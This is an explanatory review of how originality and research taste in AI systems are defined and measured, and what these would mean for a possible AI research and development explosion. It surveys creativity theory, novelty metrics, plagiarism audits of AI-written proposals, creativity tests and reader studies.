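# Originality and research taste in AI systems, and what they mean for an AI research and development explosion

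## What originality, research taste and a research explosion mean

AI research and development (R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes artificial intelligence systems more capable. The leading AI companies already use their own models for part of this work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, found that each new generation of models takes on tasks that previously needed a person. Some researchers expect this process to speed itself up until AI progress is far faster than human staff could achieve. That expectation usually depends on the assumption that models will think of new ideas and choose well among them, as well as write code.

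Whether the originality and judgement of AI systems are improving is a separate question from whether such an improvement would set off a runaway acceleration in research. Research can speed up because coding goes faster, even if AI systems contribute no new ideas. If they do contribute original ideas, a runaway acceleration may still not follow, because each advance in a field may take more work than the last.

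### Originality

Originality, or novelty, is how far an output differs from what already exists. Measuring it requires defining what "already exists" covers. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes two meanings of "new" that people often confuse. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) when it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) when nobody else has had it before either. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, so her idea is not H-creative. She still had to reach it by herself, and the credit she deserves depends on how many hints adults had given her.

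The same puzzle arises for a language model, a program that has learned from a large part of the written record. An idea it proposes may be missing from the user's request but present in its training text, or new to one field but familiar in another. Calling an idea novel therefore means little without specifying the earlier work it is compared with, such as the training data or the machine-learning papers published before a certain date. Boden also qualifies historical novelty with "so far as we know", because a search that finds no precedent may have missed one.

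Boden also sorts new ideas by how they come about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space, and finds ideas that its rules already allowed. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of those rules, so that people can have ideas they couldn't have had before.

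Her example of a transformation is the nineteenth-century chemist August Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, which is impossible under the assumption that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. His proposal opened up the whole field of aromatic chemistry, which other chemists then explored for many years.

Critics who dismiss an idea as "mere recombination" mean that its author arranged known components in a new way without changing them. Kekulé's ring structure for benzene shows how hard it can be to tell whether an idea fits that description. Strings of carbon atoms and closed curves were both familiar, so he can be said to have joined two known things. He can also be said to have dropped a rule and done something that chemistry had excluded. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one seems apt depends on how finely one lists the components and on how much followed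 from the idea.

Boden concedes that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation, since even a trivial change of rule permits structures that were impossible before, and somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. She also mentions an objection that transformation is only exploration at a higher level, a search among possible rules. She answers that exploration leaves all the initial rules in place and transformation does not. This distinguishes the two concepts but gives no way to measure how far apart they are, so it is more useful to place ideas on a scale than to sort them into two categories. Most of science is not at the transformational end of that scale. Boden holds that even scientists who have had historically new ideas, including Crick and Watson, spend most of their time exploring.

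Her definition of creativity also requires value, because novelty alone is easy to produce. A program that joined six carbon and six hydrogen atoms at random would keep producing new structures, most of them of no use to a chemist. Boden writes that a computer could "merrily produce novel combinations till Kingdom come". It is harder to prune them, keeping only the valuable ones. JAPE, one of her examples, makes punning riddles from a network of over 30,000 word entries, but its programmers still had to supply rules for what makes a word apt in each type of joke. Boden concluded in 2009 that combination was the hardest of her types of creativity for a machine, because pruning requires world knowledge that no program then had. Language models have more of that knowledge, so her ranking may no longer hold, but her distinction between producing ideas and selecting them does not depend on it.

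### Research taste

In science, much of this selection is called research taste, meaning skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results. The rest of research is implementation, which means writing code, debugging and running experiments that someone has already chosen. The table uses the example of an imaginary team that wants to train a model on less data.

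| Part of research | What the team does | Does it call on taste? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Decides to spend the next month on the quality of the training text | Yes |
| Designing experiments | Trains two small models that differ only in how the team filtered the text | Yes |
| Implementation | Writes the filter, fixes its bugs, keeps the training run from crashing | No |
| Interpreting results | Judges whether a gain in small models will survive in a large one | Yes |

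Toner and colleagues divide the work similarly, following the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write and monitor the code, find efficiency gains and build datasets. But when Toner and colleagues sort the task categories of a small qualitative study between the two jobs, they assign "analyzing results" to engineers. The inconsistency is harmless, because analysis involves both implementation, such as computing an average, and taste, such as suspecting that the average reflects a bug. They also rank the parts of AI R&D by difficulty, with engineering the easiest, followed by conducting experiments, then ideation, and finally strategy and leadership.

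Experimental taste is the part of research taste that remains once someone has chosen the research problem. It is hard to observe separately from coding skill, because a good experiment that is badly coded looks like a bad experiment. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark, or standard test for comparing systems, therefore divides each task between two AI agents: a Researcher, which describes experiments at a high level and never writes or sees the code, and a Coder, which carries them out.

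Originality and taste can occur separately. The random chemist above has plenty of originality but no taste, while a referee can judge other people's ideas well without ever having one of her own.

In public debate about AI, "taste" mostly means style. Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) covers machine-written fiction, AI-generated music and the purple websites that people now recognise as a model's work, and quotes the investor Hunter Walk's complaint that the word has lost all meaning. A choice of experiment can be tested more strictly than an opinion of a short story, because someone can run the experiment and see whether it taught them anything.

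Research taste also differs from skill at predicting what other researchers will like, although tests often measure the latter. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) give a model pairs of proposals for AI safety research and score it by its agreement with the preferences of experienced researchers. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* starts closer to the definition, with whether a model can predict that an approach will yield insights before anyone carries it out. But it measures this by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, which reflects what other researchers took up. Agreement with experts is some evidence of taste, because experts know a good deal, and it may be the only evidence available before results come in. But a model that matched a panel perfectly would also match its mistakes. Boden recalls that people reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying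 that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands, and a model that perfectly predicted his colleagues' preferences would have rejected his proposal.

### The intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea that machines might improve themselves without limit its classic form. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the fuller argument and defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, human intelligence would fall far behind,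 and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the key step in this argument. Suppose that people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is then better than people at designing machines, so it can design one beyond the best that people could design. Since people were able to design the first machine, that machine can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers adds the condition "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination or active prevention. He notes that a shortage of resources might count as a defeater or might mean that the capacity was never there. He doesn't settle which, and the question matters a good deal when computing power is scarce.

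Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that each machine would be more intelligent than the last. Intelligence can keep rising without ever passing a ceiling if each improvement is smaller than the one before. Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which human-level machines design faster processors for themselves. They would not need better ideas than the human designers had. If their speed doubles after every two years of work as they experience it, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

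Good's definition includes originality, since a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at having ideas. But he thought actual computers surpassed people in the speed and accuracy of routine calculation, while people had more imagination.

Modern versions of the argument don't require a single machine that is superior at everything. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop better AI systems that then contribute more, can begin with systems that do only part of the work. An AI research explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by AI's own research. Writers call it a software intelligence explosion when they hold the stock of chips fixed, so every gain has to come from better algorithms, training methods and other software.

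Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, explains the mechanism in terms of the number of researchers in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. He says that perhaps only a double-digit number of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today, and that a company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish the software-only form from two broader ones, in which AI also improves either chip technology alone or both chip technology and chip production. They argue that the broader forms might start more gradually, and could happen even if the software-only form never does or soon levels off.

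### The chain of claims

Applied to originality and taste, the case for an explosion needs four claims to hold.

1. AI models are gaining originality and research taste.
2. Originality and taste are scarce inputs to AI research, so that a shortage of them holds progress back.
3. A larger supply of them speeds research up.
4. Each gain makes the next one come sooner.

A study has to compare successive models against the same body of earlier work to show that they are becoming more original. The best test of taste compares a model's choices with the results when someone ran the experiments. Relevant evidence includes automatic measures of difference, blind ratings by experts, finished research projects and discoveries that specialists credit to a machine. Better judgement remains hard to distinguish from better coding, because an agent that debugs faster gets through more experiments and may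 score higher even if its choices are no better.

Whether ideas and judgement are scarce depends more on research organisations than on models. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whom companies hire. A company that lays off entry-level research engineers and recruits research scientists presumably expects to automate the engineering soon and the science later. Toner and colleagues would also like to know how much computing power companies devote to experiments that AI designed, as a sign of how far managers trust its taste.

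Besides research taste, the main candidate for the scarce input is experiment compute, the computing power used to run research experiments. Davidson told Transformer that limited compute was the strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion. A researcher with good taste learns more from each experiment, so taste may be most valuable where compute is scarcest. Researchers also disagree about whether faster progress requires original ideas or could come from many small, familiar improvements.

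The most direct evidence that originality and taste speed up research would be an increase in its pace. Toner and colleagues point to the amount of compute that a company needs to reach a fixed level of training performance. If that amount starts to fall faster, research is speeding up. However, the cause could be growth in staff or chips, or AI-written code rather than AI-supplied ideas. One of the rough gauges that Toner and colleagues propose is the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve first authorship.

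Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part took. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. Similarly, if a project spends most of its time waiting for training runs, better ideas can't shorten it much unless they reduce the number or length of those runs.

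A single speed-up, however large, does not show that gains compound. Showing that would take several rounds of improvement, each arriving sooner than the last after adjusting for extra chips and money. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI automates more and more of the research but the results are too small to drive the next round, and capabilities level off. In growth models, whether there is a fizzle or an explosion depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of further progress. In another scenario, the "expanding pie", people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Research may then move very fast while humans remain central to it.

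Early data may not show which of these views is right. Toner and colleagues found that each camp at the workshop could explain contrary evidence without changing its view. Those who expect fast progress can blame a model's failure on poor software tools that a later version will fix. When a model succeeds, those who expect slow progress can reply that the tasks automated so far were unusually easy to specify and check. Data on the upper rungs of the ladder, ideation and strategy, may arrive only shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, Toner and colleagues propose measuring how long AI systems take to get from each lower rung to the next, which gives some indication of when they will reach the top.

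## How novelty in AI output is measured

To find out whether models are becoming more original, researchers need a measure they can apply to thousands of outputs from each new model. Automatic measures differ in which earlier text they compare an output with and in what counts as a match. Both choices can make a model look more or less original than it is.

### New sequences of words

The simplest measure is n-gram novelty, the share of an output's n-grams that never occur in the training data. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words (in practice tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, illustrate the calculation with letters in place of words. Their example compares the string "lloyd" with a tiny corpus that contains "llo" but no letter y. One of the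 five letters is new, as are two of the four pairs, two of the three triples and both runs of four. Longer runs are more likely to be new, so the score depends heavily on the choice of n.

This measure detects only verbatim copying. Merrill and colleagues suggest that it sets an upper limit on novelty of meaning, because copied sentences and paraphrases both repeat an old meaning, but the measure counts paraphrases as new. Nonsense also scores well, so a model that printed random words, much like Boden's program that joins atoms at random, would get an almost perfect score.

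Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, therefore combine originality with quality. They score each output by the harmonic mean of two numbers between 0 and 1:

N = 2 × O × Q / (O + Q)

O is originality, the share of the output's n-grams that do not occur in the model's training data. Q is quality, a grade for how well the output does the task. The table applies the formula to three imaginary lines of poetry with invented scores.

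| Imaginary line | O | Q | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words in an order that makes no sense | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| A fine line copied from a published poem | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| A decent line in mostly fresh wording | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The harmonic mean for the nonsense line is 2 × 0.97 × 0.05 / (0.97 + 0.05), or about 0.10. An ordinary average would give both the nonsense and the copy about 0.5. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an output has to do reasonably well on both to score well.

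Padmakumar and colleagues applied the measure to OLMo and Pythia, two families of small models from 2023 and 2024 whose developers published the training data. The models wrote endings for simple stories, single lines of poetry, and solutions to physical problems using everyday objects, with 250 prompts per task. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the quality of the responses. The next table gives the scores of three OLMo models for runs of five tokens. The 1B and 7B models have about one and seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. The "Instruct" version also had post-training, further training to follow instructions and match human preferences.

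| Task | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B | OLMo-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: quality / originality | 0.61 / 0.38 | 0.77 / 0.37 | 0.85 / 0.42 |
| Poetry: quality / originality | 0.40 / 0.32 | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.71 |
| Tool use: quality / originality | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.56 |

The larger model had a higher combined score on every task, but on stories and tool use the gain came from quality, and originality hardly changed. This kind of novelty score can therefore rise when a model becomes more competent but no more original. Post-training raised both quality and originality, most of all in poetry. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, increased originality, but beyond a certain point quality fell so far that the combined score dropped. Explicitly asking for novelty helped a little with stories and poetry but made the tool-use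 answers worse.

The models without post-training scored lower on novelty than the reference answers that came with each dataset. OLMo-7B scored 8% lower on stories, 30% lower on poetry and 39% lower on tool use. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories, so the story scores don't support Padmakumar and colleagues' conclusion that machine text is less novel than human text.

The post-training result comes from one pair of models and differs from a 2024 finding by Ximing Lu and colleagues that such training made wording less original. Padmakumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the comparison text, because Lu's team used a large sample of the internet and their own team used the models' training data. Nobody outside the leading companies can repeat the Padmakumar team's calculation on the most capable commercial models, because the companies do not disclose those models' training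 data.

### Distance between texts

To catch paraphrases, researchers compare meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual score for comparing two lists is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. An idea counts as novel if its similarity to the closest earlier paper is low.

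Embeddings may give high similarity scores to two different solutions because they address the same problem, and low scores to two descriptions of the same method because they use different vocabulary. The scores can also fall in a narrow range. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) found that nearly all similarities between machine-learning texts were between 0.91 and 0.98, so a few hundredths decided whether two texts matched.

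*StructSim* (2026) compares ideas using a graph of their structure instead of embeddings of their whole text. In 233 comparisons where most human judges had picked the same one of two candidate ideas, the graph method matched their choice 87% of the time. Embeddings matched it 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The test covered only one small embedding model, so better ones may match the judges more often.

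Embeddings are more useful for measuring how widely a set of ideas spreads. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, compared the titles of AI-written research proposals with those of human papers on twelve topics. On average, the AI titles were 0.76 times as spread out as the human ones. This narrowing is called homogenisation, and it can occur even when each proposal looks novel by itself. Titles are only a rough guide to ideas, but the difference remained after software removed near-duplicate proposals.

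### Searching the literature

A human referee who doubts that an idea is new looks for the closest earlier paper and compares the two point by point. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that automates this procedure. A language model writes search queries for the idea, and the checker sends them, along with the idea itself, to the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. The checker then uses embeddings to narrow the results to the 100 closest papers. A model ranks these by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application, and keeps the top ten. A model then compares the idea with those ten papers, guided by 15 expert-labelled examples, and returns "novel" or "not novel" with reasons.

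The checker counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation. An idea also counts as novel if it combines familiar purposes, mechanisms or evaluations in a new way, or applies them in a new field.

On 32 ideas held back for testing, the checker had an accuracy of 0.81 and a kappa of 0.59, according to Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Two judges who each call about half the ideas novel will agree about half the time even if both are guessing. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

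kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The checker's observed agreement of 0.81 and its kappa imply chance agreement of about 0.54, since (0.81 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) is about 0.59. The two experts who labelled the ideas also co-wrote the paper, and their kappa with each other was 0.68 when they judged the ideas only against the supplied papers.

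The checker thus comes close to expert agreement, but it was tested on easier cases, because Shahid and colleagues kept only ideas on which the experts had reached a consensus. The test also covered only 32 ideas, so the accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 65% to 91%.

A second checker did less well on the harder task of reproducing a graded scale. In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Shen and colleagues (2026) represent an idea's problem, method and findings separately. Their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.384 with working researchers' average ratings of 93 ideas. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. Zhang and colleagues point out that GPT-5 Mini, a small general-purpose model, scored 0.385, so the more elaborate method had no advantage here. Shen and colleagues consider their result strong because pairs of experts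 agree no better with each other. I don't find that comparison reassuring, because averaging several ratings cancels out some individual quirks, so the average should be easier to predict than one expert's opinion.

Novelty checks matter most inside "AI scientist" systems, programs that generate ideas, run experiments and write papers, because these systems use the checks to choose which ideas receive computing power. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, audited seven existing checks and one of their own. They took 95 papers that appeared after the judging model's training ended and had a model rewrite each as four proposals that look new. A good check should reject a proposal when the original paper is in the pool of earlier work and pass it when the original is missing. A second set contains 400 AI-generated ideas, all of which a good check should pass,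 because each has at least one contribution that was absent from the earlier work and that researchers later published.

The table shows four of the existing checks and the new one, ClaimNov. Si and colleagues built a well-known generator of research proposals, and AI Scientist and CoI-Agent are research systems. ARC's check just matches words.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the original missing (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
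|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The perfect catch rate of the check by Si and colleagues means little, because the check also rejected nearly everything else. ClaimNov splits a proposal into two or three claims, looks for earlier work that covers each one, and gives the results to a model for a verdict. Its performance on whole proposals was not statistically different from CoI-Agent's. It did better when Liu and colleagues inserted one old contribution into each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov passed 91 of these and CoI-Agent passed 76. Being able to pass such ideas is useful because most research builds on earlier work.

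Even a model that can tell what is new may not report it clearly. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six leading models on 40 questions from newly accepted papers that appeared after the models' training. When asked for a yes or no on whether earlier work had studied each question, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered no for 98% of them, but its ordinary answers said so plainly for only 8%. Most of these ordinary answers acknowledged that the question was open but said earlier papers had done most of the research. Across the six models, 34 of 43 claims that a cited paper nearly answered the question were wrong. When asked to check the cited papers separately, the models rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

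Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a wider gap between their judgements and their answers. Zyskind raised Astra's rate of plain answers from 8% to 95% by building each answer from its separate judgements. Current models can therefore recognise an open question fairly reliably when given the relevant papers, and much of the apparent failure comes from how people ask.

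### Disguised copying

In the audit by Liu and colleagues, the original paper was in a pool of at most 20 papers. Finding it in the whole literature is harder. Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to assume that each one copied something and to look for the source. Thirty-six were new proposals from Si and colleagues' generator, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 were showcase examples from that project and AI Scientist.

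The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that maps one-to-one onto one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the source papers' authors to confirm each case. Those authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. The figure rises to 36% if it includes the unconfirmed cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors.

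One showcase proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", followed the steps of a 2023 paper on measuring a model's confidence. It used the term "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". Expert reviewers in the original study missed the similarity, probably because they were rating novelty and not looking for a source.

Software also missed much of the copying. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 known papers. When shown a disguised version alongside its source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognised the copying in about 89% of cases. When they had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, the rates fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 68.5% for GPT-4o. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar caught none of the 36 cases they were given. These tools can therefore compare two texts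 fairly well but often fail to find the source.

The 24% figure may be too high, because experts who expect plagiarism may see too much of it. In four cases, the source papers' authors lowered the score by two points or more. The study included no human-written proposals, so it cannot show whether machines copy more than people do. But it shows that a novelty rating is weak evidence of originality when it comes from a reader who isn't looking for a source or a program that cannot find one.

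### Ideas published after the cutoff

Another approach is to give a model only the literature up to a certain date and check whether its ideas match later papers, which avoids having to judge novelty. *Reconstruction* (2026) applies this to single papers by showing the model earlier references under anonymous labels and asking it to propose what the paper went on to propose. Jiang ran a broader test, comparing 200 AI-generated ideas with 27,589 machine-learning papers from June 2023 to December 2025 and scoring each match by the later paper's citations and place of publication. Of the 100 ideas from a system that searched the earlier literature, 81% matched a later paper, compared with 42% of the 100 from the same model given only a topic.

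Among the ideas from the literature-searching system, those that a model judge rated more novel tended to score lower against later papers (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. Another explanation is that ideas far from other researchers' work deserve high novelty ratings and also match few papers. Jiang acknowledges that scoring ideas against later papers favours conformity.

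The result also depends on what counts as a match. At a similarity threshold of 0.93, nearly all of Jiang's ideas matched something, and the literature-searching system led by a factor of only 1.1. At 0.965, it led by a factor of 3.8. Broad ideas have an advantage under a loose standard. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 624 forecasting rounds on 52 topics, and the small Qwen2.5 models outscored GPT-4.1. The Qwen2.5 forecasts were also broader, and Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the lead came from this breadth.

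### What the model has already read

Tests against later papers work only if the model has not read those papers. Jiang's split falls in June 2023, but the training data of his model, Llama 3.3, runs to December 2023. The model may therefore have read some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate, although Jiang describes those six months as a safety margin. Both halves of his comparison used the same model, so the overlap casts more doubt on the match rates than on the difference between them.

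A model can still remember a paper that is withheld from it. Zyskind replaced the closest earlier paper in each model's list with one that shared only the topic. The share of evasive answers fell by 47 percentage points when the model did not remember the missing paper, but by only 14 points when it did.

Training a model from scratch on old text gives researchers more control. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this and tests for leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If the model can answer a question about an event after its cutoff, later knowledge has probably entered the training text, for instance through a modern edition of an old book. Such models are far less capable than current ones, so researchers can use them to show that a test is free of leaked knowledge but can learn little from them about originality in frontier models.

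### Models grading models

Most of these methods use a language model as a judge at some stage. In the work of Padmakumar and colleagues, GPT-4o's quality grades correlated with human grades at 0.53 to 0.62, which is good enough for comparing averages but not for trusting a single score. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generated the ideas, disguised the papers and judged the results. Models tend to give their own writing higher grades, so a different judge might have produced different error rates.

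Model judges also give vague ideas high novelty scores. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) compared several idea generators on 100 starting points, with models grading both novelty and quality. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without special tools, had the highest novelty score, 3.73 out of 4, and the lowest quality score, 1.00. Its ideas were too vague for any earlier paper to show that they weren't new. Training a system to maximise that novelty score would produce more vague ideas.

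## Creativity tests, fiction and product ideas

If newer models are becoming more original in general, the change should appear outside research too. Researchers now give language models the standard tests that psychologists use to measure originality in people. Readers and shoppers can also compare human and machine work without knowing which is which.

### Divergent-thinking tests

Divergent thinking is the ability to produce many varied ideas in response to an open question. The Divergent Association Task (DAT) tests it by asking for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example answer that begins with "volcano", "violin", "democracy" and "carpet". Software scores the answer by using embeddings to measure the distance in meaning between each pair of words, then averaging the distances. Changing "carpet" to "cello" would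 lower the score, because "cello" is close in meaning to "violin".

In the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), participants come up with creative uses for an everyday object, such as a bottle. Using the bottle as a vase is a common idea and should get a low originality score, while grinding it up to fill an hourglass should get a higher one. Human judges can score the answers, but many studies now use software.

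Even in people, a high score is limited evidence of creativity. *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which divergent thinking correlated at only 0.27 with other measures related to creativity. A wide vocabulary may be enough for a high score on the DAT, since a program that drew ten nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well.

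Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *IDEAFix* that models' training data may also have included the tests. When Haase and colleagues mentioned the DAT in the prompt, the models' average result rose from the 53rd to the 60th percentile of human scores. Familiarity with the test could explain the rise, but naming the test may simply have made its aim clearer.

Haase and colleagues tested 14 models in February and March 2025 and compared the results with scores published for GPT-4 in 2023. On the DAT, GPT-4 had averaged 84.6 in one 2023 study, while its successor GPT-4o averaged only 77.3. This is a very large drop, with an effect size (the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation) of 2.4. A comparison with another 2023 study also showed a drop, with an effect size of 2.0. On the AUT, the average originality score rose from 3.22 to 3.67, an effect size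 of 1.4. This rise narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the earlier study had used only five objects, so a large improvement is still possible.

Haase and colleagues found no evidence that models had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months. Differences in method may explain part of the DAT decline, because separate teams tested the two models and scores depend heavily on the prompt. In 2025, only 3 of 1,061 AUT responses reached the top 10% of the human range.

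Hou and colleagues tested 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on eight tasks that included the DAT and AUT. Overall scores rose with release date, but several measures reward differences from existing text, and more recent training data includes more of that text. The table gives the results for four models on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Divergent thinking | Creative writing | Mathematics and coding |
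|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored about twice as high as the small Mistral model in writing and in mathematics and coding, but only 13% higher in divergent thinking. Hou and colleagues suspect that developers train their models for the first two domains and pay little attention to divergent thinking.

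Models that did well on one measure of a task usually did well on its other measures, but scores in different domains correlated only weakly. Correlations were weakest for measures of novelty. The correlation between surprise in short stories and finding unusual solutions to coding problems was −0.25. Hou and colleagues explain that each novelty measure compares a model's output with something different, such as earlier human writing or the known solutions to a problem. A gain on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will have more original research ideas.

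### Fiction

*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which professional writers judged early machine fiction. The machine stories passed a tenth to a third as many creativity tests as stories by successful authors.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) later found that the result depends on who is reading and how the model was trained. The researchers asked 28 writers from leading graduate writing programmes to imitate acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from instructions and examples. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors, at a median cost of $81 per author.

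The trained writers and 516 general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the machine's excerpt.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better writing | 27% | 58% |
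| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better writing | 57% | 70% |

The percentages for the prompted models are conversions from the study's odds ratios. These ratios can make preferences look stronger than they were. For example, the odds ratio of 8.16 for trained writers judging the style of fine-tuned ChatGPT is the odds of choosing the machine (74 to 26) divided by the odds of choosing the human (26 to 74).

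Fine-tuning also removed most of the features that make prose recognizable as machine-written. The detection program Pangram identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes a similar reversal among 28 expert judges, but apparently in the same experiment, so it should not count as a replication. In interviews afterwards, some of the experts said that preferring the machine's writing had made them less confident in their own taste.

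These results show that a model from 2024 could write a convincing page in an existing author's style. They are much weaker evidence of originality, because the task rewarded imitation and the prompts specified the content in detail.

Models look less original in plot and structure. *StoryScope* (2026) used 304 narrative features to compare human stories with stories that five models wrote from the same 10,272 prompts. The models' stories formed a tight cluster, well apart from the human ones. Software could still tell the two groups apart with high accuracy after edits to the style. Better prose can therefore hide the similar choices that models keep making about how a story goes.

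### Product ideas

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas from MBA students with 200 from GPT-4. Each idea was for a product that college students could buy for $50 or less. Although the paper is recent, its main result describes an old model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

An online panel rated how novel each idea seemed compared with other products they had seen, on a five-point scale from 0% (not at all novel) to 100% (extremely novel). Human ideas averaged 40.6%, and GPT-4's averaged 36.7%, or 36.1% when the prompt included six successful earlier ideas. The gap between people and GPT-4 is statistically significant but is only about a sixth of a step on the scale.

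GPT-4 did better on usefulness to buyers. The average likelihood of purchase was 40.4% for the students' ideas and 46.4% for GPT-4's, or 49.3% when it was given the examples. Thirty-five of the 40 highest-rated ideas came from GPT-4. Rewriting the students' ideas in GPT-4's style made no significant difference, so more persuasive writing doesn't seem to explain the gap.

A more recent experiment found that models were ahead on originality as well. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people and seven models to invent features for ordinary products such as backpacks and sofas. A single model then rewrote every idea in the same plain style, and about 1,000 people rated the results from 1 to 5. When the task was to address an unmet need, human ideas averaged 2.57 for originality and every model scored higher.

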